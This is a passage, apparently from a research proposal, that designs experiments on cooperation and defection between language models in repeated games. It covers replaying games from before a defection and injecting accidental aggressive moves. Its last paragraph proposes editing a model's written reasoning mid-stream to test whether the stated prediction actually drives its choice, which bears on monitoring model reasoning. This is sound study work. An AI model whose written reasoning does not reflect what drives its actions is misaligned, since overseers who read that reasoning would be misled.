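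5. **Replay the game.** The researchers return to the point just before the model's first defection, make it cooperate for several rounds and see what its partner does.

The model's pessimism is self-fulfilling if the bad record makes it defect and its partner then defects, but the partner keeps cooperating in the replay. If the partner also defects in the replay, the pessimistic forecast was correct. With about 90 games in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 70% to 50%.

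An experiment could provoke the models with random accidents instead of a false record. In Payne's game, an accident sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was unintended. Adding such accidents to a stag hunt would show whether a single misread move can lead two cooperative models to defect against each other.

The researchers could test written reasoning in a similar way by stopping a model partway through its reasoning, replacing only the sentence that predicts its partner's move, and letting it continue. If the model still made the same choice after many such replacements, the written prediction probably did not cause that choice.
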